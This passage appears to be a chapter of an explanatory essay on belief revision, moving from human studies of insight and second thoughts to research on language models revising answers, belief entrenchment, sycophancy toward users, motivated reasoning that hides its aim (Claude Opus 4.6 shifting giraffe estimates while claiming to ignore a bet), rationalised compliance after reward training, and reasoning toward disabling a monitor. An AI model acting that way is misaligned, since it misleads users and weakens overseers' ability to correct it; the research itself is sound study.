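Van de Calseyde and Efendić measured difficulty mainly by how far people's first guesses were from the truth, so this pattern was partly built into the measure. But they found it again when they measured difficulty by how much first guesses varied. The pattern is hard to use in practice because someone guessing doesn't know how far off she is and has to go by how unsure she feels.

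### When an answer arrives suddenly

Some answers come with a sudden feeling of having seen the solution, often called an "aha" experience. In *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions* (2016), Carola Salvi and colleagues gave people several kinds of puzzle. In one, people looked for a word that goes with three others, as "apple" goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". After each solution, they reported whether it had come suddenly or step by step. For these word puzzles, 94% of the sudden solutions were correct, compared with 78% of the step-by-step ones. For picture puzzles, the figures were 78% and 63%.

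The odds that a word-puzzle solution was right were therefore about 3.5 to 1 if it came step by step and about 16 to 1 if it came suddenly. Taken as evidence, the feeling of suddenness multiplied the odds of being right by about 4.4 for word puzzles and 2.1 for picture puzzles. Part of the difference may come from time pressure. People who were running out of time sometimes offered doubtful answers, which they mostly described as worked out step by step.

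Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether the "aha" feeling from solving a puzzle can make a claim seem more likely to be true. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), they showed 300 people factual claims in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" is no evidence about how heavy the metal is, but people rated a claim as more likely to be true if they had solved its anagram, even when the claim was false. The effect was stronger when solving the anagram had given them an "aha" experience.

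*Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022) reported that the same approach made broad beliefs seem truer, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed. The first experiment, including a direct replication, had 3,000 participants. In a second experiment, with 1,564 participants, the effect occurred only if people read the claim at the moment they solved the anagram.

These results are compatible with Salvi's. In the word puzzles, a person who thinks of "apple" can quickly check it against all three clues, so the answer that comes with the feeling has usually been tested. In Laukkonen's experiments, people could check their solution to the anagram, but the feeling of solving it also made the claim seem truer. Someone who has a sudden realization about her career or about ethics should therefore ask what produced the feeling. She may have found a neat way of putting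 an idea, which would feel satisfying whether or not the idea was true. The studies are even less of a guide to "aha" remarks in a language model's chain of thought, since we can't assume that a similar feeling lies behind them.

### Considering the opposite

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People criticised the study that went against their view and accepted the other, and both groups became more convinced of their view.

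In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions for reducing the bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more. It also worked better in another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

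One likely reason is that the second instruction gives people something specific to do. A person who already thinks she is being fair can't do much with advice to be fair, but she can ask whether she would have complained about a small sample if she had liked the result.

These participants were judging new evidence, so the experiments don't directly show that considering the opposite helps someone who is only thinking. Herzog and Hertwig's instructions and the imaginary friend are closer to that case. Their results suggest that pushing people away from their first view helps if that view was badly wrong but hurts if it was nearly right. It is therefore safer to use the exercise to find objections and judge them on their merits than to treat it as a reason to change one's mind by a fixed amount.

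She should also be careful about what she concludes if she can't think of many objections. Tormala and colleagues found that people trusted their thoughts less when they had trouble coming up with more. If the same happens with objections, someone who sets out to list ten and gets stuck at four may dismiss those four, even though getting stuck doesn't make them weaker.

### Why some second thoughts help and others harden a view

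Students taking an exam reconsidered answers because they doubted them. Tesser and Cowan's students had no particular doubt about the people they had read about, but the experimenters told them to keep thinking. Doubt directs attention to a possible mistake, while dwelling on an impression mostly brings up thoughts that agree with it. This may also be why the fear of being wrong can lead people to think of points against their own view.

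The tasks also differ in how easily a person can rule out a bad idea. An exam answer has to fit the question and everything else the student remembers about the subject, but almost anything a reader adds about a fictitious person will fit a description of four adjectives. People thinking about strangers, political opponents or the distant future often have similarly little to check their ideas against.

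People can correct only some of their mistakes, even with a strong reason to doubt their answers. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people answered eight questions designed to suggest an attractive wrong answer and got an average of 2.7 right. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average rose only to 3.9, so they fixed fewer than a quarter of their errors. They had new evidence because they were told which answers were wrong, whereas someone thinking alone would also have had to find the errors.

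We can't tell from these studies which of these differences matters most. The experiments in which views hardened were mostly about opinions with no answer key, while those in which answers improved were about facts, so the type of question varied along with the other differences. We also learn little from the exam studies about the answers students looked at again and kept. In a better test, researchers would ask people for their credences on questions that can be settled later, such as whether a bill will pass, then randomly assign them to think or do something else, and ask again. They could then check whether the direction of the change was predictable and whether people became more accurate. Dorst's word-completion experiment measured both, but his participants were searching for words rather than reconsidering an opinion.

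Ruth's question about killing sheep is closer to Tesser and Cowan's task than to an exam, because nobody can look up the answer. But mere thought tends to push people further in the direction they already lean. Ruth started at 0.3, leaning towards thinking the killing was not wrong, so mere thought would probably have moved her lower. Instead she went up to 0.7, so this kind of drift is an unlikely explanation, though her new friends or her mood might still have moved her.

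## Language models that revise checkable answers

Students who change an exam answer go from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model hundreds of times per question and read the working it wrote before each answer. When they know the right answers, they can measure how much changing an answer helps or hurts accuracy.

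### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Since each token depends on the earlier ones, the model can build on an intermediate result from hundreds of tokens back, whether that result is right or wrong.

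*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how developers usually train these models. They first train the model on examples of long chains of thought, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second stage, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes text like that in the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Correcting a mistake is therefore rewarded more than leaving it in, but no more than avoiding it. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model had a good reason to change its answer.

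Longer reasoning now brings large gains. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical apparatus from images, gave OpenAI's Sol the same 200 six-step questions at low and high effort. Sol got 59.5% exactly right at low effort and 74.0% at high effort. On ten questions about driven pendulums, its score rose from four to ten. These figures compare whole attempts, so the gain could have come from correcting wrong answers or from working more carefully before reaching a first answer.

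### A million chains of thought

The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to passages where a model writes something like "wait" and starts again, which people came to call "aha" moments. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether such changes of course make answers more accurate.

They trained three small models, with about 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and saved copies at regular intervals. The smallest, a version of Qwen2.5, worked on 500 mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to let one out. Its 20 saved copies each tried every problem eight times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 640 attempts per problem. The two larger models did only mathematics, and the three models together made more than a million attempts.

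A chain of thought counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "I was wrong" and another model, GPT-4o, judged that the text after the phrase materially revised the plan, for example by switching from completing the square to factoring. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all attempts. For the smallest model, attempts with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest. Shifts didn't become more helpful as training went on. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then looked for a stricter "aha" moment, in which a model that had kept failing a problem and had rarely shifted on it began to do better when it shifted. Their detector found this in 1.79% of samples. They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a way for models to correct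 themselves.

### What the gap measures

The figures for the smallest model look different when separated by task.

| Task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it shifted or not. Only 41% of the attempts without a shift did, so Rush Hour lowers the average accuracy of shifted attempts much more. Without Rush Hour, accuracy averages about 15% with a shift and 28% without one, so attempts without a shift were right less than twice as often, instead of six times as often.

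In mathematics, shifted attempts were still 8.3 percentage points less likely to be right when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. They made this comparison because harder problems might have caused more shifts. The penalty was also 8.3 points for the larger Qwen model and 5.3 points for the third model, a version of Llama 3.1. When they compared attempts at the same crossword clue, the apparent advantage of shifting could have been due to chance.

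The mathematics result is solid, but it doesn't show that shifting did any harm. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. Ninety go smoothly, and 54 of those are right. The other ten run into a contradiction and would all fail if the model kept its method, but it changes method and gets three of them right. Shifted attempts are then right 30% of the time and the others 60%, even though shifting helped. To measure a shift's effect, researchers have to compare the answer after it with the answer the model would otherwise have given.

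The result does help someone decide whether to trust an answer. In mathematics, about 1.2% of the smallest model's right attempts contained a shift, compared with 3.3% of its wrong ones. A shift therefore has a Bayes factor of about 0.35 for the answer being right, and seeing one should lower a reader's credence in the answer from 32% to 14%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar finding from harder benchmarks, where wrong responses switched between lines of thought about five times as often as right ones.

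It is less clear how far these results apply to stronger models. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found that shifts went with lower accuracy in mathematics for these models too. But R1 got only about 53% of the problems right, on a test where the best models scored above 95% by 2025, according to *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, which may have left R1 too little room to reason. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also give two incompatible figures for how often R1 shifted on these problems, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the appendix.

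### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then tried prompting the change. After each attempt, they queried the model again with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, a ratio close to that of the students changing exam answers.

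Three numbers determine whether revising helps. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% |
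| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | 40.0% |

The smallest model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it had twice as many to correct as to spoil. A model that started at 80% accuracy and revised in the same way would lose about 14 percentage points. The Llama model lost accuracy because it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

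Some of these changes would have happened even if the model had just tried each problem again with the same settings. Its second answer would then be exactly as likely to be right as its first, so on average it would correct as many answers as it spoiled and its accuracy would stay at 32.2%. Chance differences between attempts could therefore account for the 23,500 spoiled answers and a similar number of corrections, but not for the other 27,000 corrections.

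The second pass helped, but the suggestion to reconsider may not have been the reason. The added line also told the model to think step by step, and the model got a new token allowance for the second pass. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro didn't run a second pass without the suggestion, so they can't separate these effects.

The gain was also larger when the model had been uncertain, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of mathematics attempts, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 for the rest. Part of that difference might have appeared even if the model had simply started over, because choosing the most uncertain attempts partly selects those that went unusually badly, and the next attempt at the same problem will tend to go better.

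Two attempts help more if something can pick the better one. At least one of the smallest model's two answers was right 48% of the time, so a perfect checker would have added another 7 percentage points. A program such as Lean can check mathematical proofs, including the proofs about 3-SAT.

### What training has changed

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct themselves when they reviewed their answers without outside feedback, a process the paper calls intrinsic self-correction. They sometimes did worse after the review. A later paper, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), summarises the result as a drop in performance on every benchmark.

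Developers have since trained models by rewarding correct final answers, and the resulting chains of thought contain a lot of checking. Kang and colleagues measured how much this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of thought on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, and used another model to find every point where the text reached a possible answer. They called the text between consecutive answers a reflection.

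More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain was small, but the models of 2023 had often lost accuracy when they revised their answers.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long chains of thought helps if the reflections in them change so little. They cut chains of thought off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each version, with the same total number of tokens each time. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often,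 and 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Their method misses one kind of useful revision. If a model abandons a hopeless approach before reaching any answer, the change counts as part of the first attempt. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from such changes.

When models do try again after failing, they often fail in the same way. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task with explicit rules, such as not copying existing test questions, and had them reflect and try again. Reflection raised the pass rate, but 85% of 567 such attempts repeated the original type of failure. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did. Omar had the same difficulty when he reread his argument about the bridge.

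### Picture puzzles and newer models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the form and arrangement of words and pictures stand for a phrase. Solvers often have to reinterpret a clue, which gives them many chances to change their answers. Every model's final answers were right more often than its first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. The table gives the results for six of the models.

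| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |

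Qwen 3.8 Max was almost four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, so it would gain from revising even on much easier puzzles. MiniMax M3 gained only because nearly all its first answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, revising at the same rates would have lowered its score by 3.6 points.

These figures cover only attempts whose text showed both a first and a final answer, and such attempts can be unrepresentative. Another model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, was right in 86% of them but on only 41% of all the puzzles.

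Guo and colleagues also examined attempts in which a model's text noted a conflict between its answer and the clues. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of these attempts contained no effective revision afterwards. To test whether the earlier reasoning was hindering revision, they took 60 attempts in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had reached a wrong answer and noted a conflict. The model kept the wrong answer 57% of the time when it continued from its existing text, and 25% of the time when it started again with only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

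The existing text had evidently kept the model from changing its answer. But starting again raised the number of right answers only from 6 to 11, because the model mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Guo and colleagues also had it make three separate attempts and choose among them. With fresh starts, the right answer appeared in 16 of the 60 sets of attempts, twice as many as when the attempts continued from the old text, but the model chose it in only 10. Starting again also caused more errors in cases where the original answer had been right.

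The text that researchers can see is sometimes very short. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, which leaves little room for an argument about a picture. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write, so the visible text may not show when or why an answer changed.

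### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer, so the researchers designed new tasks to find when longer reasoning does harm. Accuracy could fall on these tasks, but because the researchers built them to produce such failures, the results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use.

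Longer reasoning can make models worse at recognising questions that have no determinate answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on this task, with models either answering directly or reasoning first at one of four increasing lengths. Accuracy fell from 77.1% with direct answers to 62.1% with the longest reasoning. On control questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed at about 82% however long the model reasoned. A model that keeps looking for an answer may eventually write down a plausible one even when the question has none.

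Models also often keep reasoning after their accuracy has peaked. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six models for an answer at different points in their reasoning. Averaged across benchmarks, between 41% and 74% of the reasoning came after the peak, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below it. Most late steps had no effect, but among those that had one, losses became more common relative to gains.

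These losses are probably somewhat overstated, because accuracy measured at many points varies partly by chance, and the highest measurement is likely to be a lucky one. Nobody can know during the reasoning where the peak will be, either. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead tracks what happens after a model first reaches a correct solution. From there, further reasoning can only leave the answer right or make it wrong, so this method can detect harm but can't weigh it against the corrections that longer reasoning makes in other attempts.

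The effect also varies between models given the same task. On the CaveBench questions where Sol gained 14.5 points from higher effort, Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Even Sol did worse on one apparatus, scoring five out of ten instead of seven, though a difference that small could be chance. *CaveBench* suggests that a model making more effort may take in more details of an image but misinterpret some of them, and that these mistakes then affect the rest of its reasoning.

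If a model has misread an image, more reasoning may help very little. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual tasks that people find much easier than models do. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its score from two to nine but made each task nearly a hundred times as expensive. Spending 31 times as much on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no improvement. The models could reason at length, but they hadn't extracted the right information from the images.

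## Language models reasoning about open questions

Researchers can tell whether reconsidering an answer helps a language model if they have an answer key. Nobody has one for whether a research paper deserves publication or whether voting should be compulsory, and forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known. On such questions, a single change of mind can look the same whether it comes from insight or motivated drift. Over hundreds of questions, however, drift can be regular enough for an observer to predict which way the model's opinion will move.

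### Predicting the change from the starting point

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for one such pattern. By the martingale property, a reasoner's starting credence shouldn't help anyone predict how it will change. He and colleagues record a credence b before each step of reasoning and the change Δb after it, and then fit a straight line through the results:

Δb = M × b + constant.

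The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a reasoner with the martingale property, it is zero apart from chance variation. A positive slope means that higher credences tend to rise relative to lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 does not change, a credence of 0.8 rises to 0.83 on average and one of 0.2 falls to 0.17. After five such steps, 0.8 would become 0.98.

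The score can't detect every kind of drift. If a model raised all its credences by 0.2, the constant would absorb the change and the slope would be zero.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third kind, the model had to accept or reject a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, using its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to question their existing opinion, told to argue only for it, or given no special instructions. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, assigned a credence after each step.

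Step-by-step reasoning gave 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction, and the slope was positive in 51 of them.

| Type of question | Average slope per step | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | ± 0.011 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | ± 0.013 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | ± 0.012 |

The paper-review average appears to use the slopes' absolute values. Three of the 18 slopes were negative, and counting them as negative lowers the average to about 0.057. Telling models to question their opinions barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. When models debated forecasts, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

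Larger scores went with worse forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, a score of zero corresponded to an average squared error slightly below 0.25, which is the error from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to an error above 0.25. For paper reviews, He and colleagues couldn't show the same relationship, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

### Other explanations for a positive slope

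A positive slope can also come from first answers that were too cautious. Suppose that events a model first puts at 70% happen 72% of the time, and events it first puts at 30% happen 28% of the time. If one step of good reasoning corrects both figures, the slope is 0.04 / 0.4, or 0.1. The model has violated the martingale property, but only because its first answers were miscalibrated, and the reasoning has improved them. Caution is a less plausible explanation when the slope persists over many steps. With a slope of 0.1 at each of five steps, 70% would become 82%, so the first answers must have been much too cautious for this explanation to hold.

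*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model's answer would be right if it had to stop now from the probability that its final answer will be right, given everything it has written so far. The first can rise predictably, as it does for someone halfway through a long division. The second is already an expectation about the end of the reasoning, so it can't be expected to rise or fall.

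The link with worse forecasts suggests that caution wasn't the main cause of the slopes. But He and colleagues compared different setups, including some that told models to ignore opposing arguments. They also found that changes moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average, but this is weak evidence of good reasoning because they measured absolute distance from the truth, which rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 75% chance of being true, raising a credence from 75% to 100% lowers the average distance from 0.375 to 0.25 but raises the average squared error from 0.19 to 0.25.

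A more basic problem is that the credences were the judge's. GPT-4o read the question and the whole list of reasoning steps, and gave a probability after each step as an independent observer. The starting credence was therefore GPT-4o's, and the model under test may have started with a different one.

This might explain the three negative slopes. All of them came from paper reviews in which models were told to argue only for their existing opinion, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. If a model argued for rejecting nearly every paper, the judge's highest credences would have fallen furthest, making the slope negative.

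Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Its credences correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who scored small samples. So GPT-4o probably read the reasoning much as others would. But the text a model writes may not match its internal state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, models' internal beliefs changed in a more Bayesian way than their stated beliefs, at least in early rounds.

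Random scoring errors, by contrast, would have hidden some entrenchment. If the judge happens to score the first credence too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the size of this effect. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope would be

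−σ² / (V + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the scoring errors and V is the variance of the true credences. With standard deviations of 0.1 for the errors and 0.3 for the credences, the slope would be −0.1. He and colleagues' positive slopes may therefore be underestimates. But this calculation assumes that the errors at different steps are unrelated, and a judge that scores a whole chain of thought at once may repeat the same error throughout.

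### Newer measurements

The six models are now old, and DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment. The results may therefore not carry over to current reasoning models.

Akke and colleagues applied a corrected version of the score to five models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models searched for good combinations of items, such as chemical ingredients, over ten rounds of simulated experiments. After each round they saw the results and chose what to test next. The corrected slopes were negative, which means the models overreacted to new data. Their credences moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

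This is consistent with He and colleagues' findings, because Akke's models kept receiving evidence, while the models in He's study could add only their own reasoning to what they were given. A model could overreact to new results and still become more set in its opinion when left to think. Models also don't always overreact to evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tested them on rules with exceptions and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended thinking reduced the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

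In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read a model's probabilities directly instead of using a judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They shifted much less when the model first saw five answers it had given independently. The drift therefore does not come only from scoring by another model, though this was a small model repeating answers without reasoning about them.

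Asking a model which of its own answers to trust may not help. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from the middle of its reasoning and a different final answer. The model chose the final answer at least 95% of the time on each of two question sets. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on one set and 6.7% on the other.

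### Estimates that favour a good cause

A better way to detect motivated drift is to change which answer the model would prefer while keeping the question the same. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, and tried the good cause on each side.

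The bet contains no information about giraffes, so a model's estimates should fall on the good cause's side about half the time. They did so about 90% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 58% of the time for GPT-5.6. Cautious first answers can't explain these results, because the same model answered the same question with the good cause on each side.

In one attempt, an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly claiming to ignore the bet. Each revision used a plausible number of spots per giraffe, so a reader might not have noticed a problem with any single revision. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often admitted that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause.

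Models also tended to reason longer when their first estimate was on the bad side, much as Nadia planned to keep thinking until the considerations favoured the job abroad.

The bet is artificial, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies. They found a similar bias in a more realistic case, where Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than another company. The standard instructions for Anthropic's chat service often greatly reduced the bias in the giraffe task, but the models' reasoning still contained no mention of the remaining bias.

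### Conversations, reading and disagreement

Models also change their opinions during long conversations and after reading. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after such activities. The conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to grant unsafe requests. In each conversation, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. For the reading and research tasks, the researchers asked about 51 political issues and used material on political and historical figures and their writings.

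| Model | Changed position after debate | After persuasion using information | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

These changes aren't necessarily faults, because a book or another speaker's argument is evidence. A model that never changed its position would not be learning from what it read. The percentages also include any changes that would have happened if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. This can't have had much effect on the figure for GPT-5's political positions, since only 1.7% changed after research.

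Whether a change of position counts as learning depends on what caused it. Geng and colleagues compared five kinds of appeal, including relevant information and the opinions of prominent people. Information should usually count for more than those opinions. It changed 27.2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's positions, while the opinions of prominent people changed 15.1%. For GPT-OSS-120B, both figures were 24.4%, which suggests that the content of the appeal made little difference.

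A model that reads 80,000 words from one political side has seen selected evidence, like the councillor who hears only the consultant's case for a tram line. Geng and colleagues found that longer conservative texts generally caused larger shifts, while shifts from progressive texts usually came early.

A user who merely disagrees provides much less evidence than a book. Suppose users object to 20% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An objection then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of the answer being wrong, so a model that was 90% confident in its answer should become 75% confident. It should check its answer but not adopt the user's. If the same user objects again without giving a new reason, the model's confidence should hardly change further.

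*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations between simulated users and ten models. The most common changes between turns were from neutral to agreement with the claim (76 times) and from neutral to disagreement (63 times). Models typically moved towards the user's side. When users asked directly for an opinion, models tended to decline at first and then gradually give in. When users argued a case, models conceded points from the first turn. If a model moves towards whichever side the user takes, its changes can't depend on whether the claim is true.

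Models can start giving in to a user at different points in their reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined models that answered questions about images while a user insisted on a wrong answer. In some cases, the model's description of the image changed to match the user's belief. In others, its reasoning stayed correct and only the final answer changed. A reader could catch a final answer that contradicts the reasoning from the text alone, but would have to look at the image to catch a false description.

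### Rewards that fix the conclusion

Training can also settle a conclusion before the reasoning starts. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, to each favour a particular kind of answer. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests, and others for always recommending a gamble, always recommending a safe option, always choosing an immediate payment, or always choosing a delayed one. They then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite.

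Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less and produced more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples himself, 46 of his scores were within one point of Gemini's.

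Reward can teach a model something true if it depends on whether the answer is good. But here, training rewarded each model for the same choice every time, whether the gamble was worth more or less than the safe option. Models trained in opposite directions then argued for opposite conclusions, so their arguments are poor evidence about which choice was better.

The main test made rationalising more likely because it asked the model for its own answer before taking it through the principles. When the model was simply told to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily. Betley's results suggest that larger and more recent models can also reason towards a favoured answer, but those experiments didn't show which part of training caused this.

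### What developers tell models to do

Reasoning that can lead a model to an estimate about giraffes might also lead it to do something drastic, such as disabling the software that monitors it. Developers have written guidance that applies to such cases.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation, but it prohibits some actions entirely. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning" or has somehow become convinced that ethics requires otherwise. Claude can still disagree and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't, for example, resist when the appropriate people tell it to stop an action.

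OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Under a new section, models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model that reasoned its way to disabling its monitor would therefore violate the Spec, even if its argument seemed good.

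Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### The case for holding firm, and its cost

Whether a model should act on arguments that convince it depends on how many of them are wrong, as it did for Omar and his bridge. Suppose a model would be convinced by 100 wrong arguments for drastic acts for every 10 right ones. Never acting on such arguments is then the better policy, unless missing a right one is more than ten times as bad as acting on a wrong one.

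The risk of manipulation strengthens the case, because people who want the model to do something harmful can keep trying arguments until one works. That argument may then work on every copy of the model, whereas different people would tend to fall for different arguments. Askell and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the advantages of clear rules.

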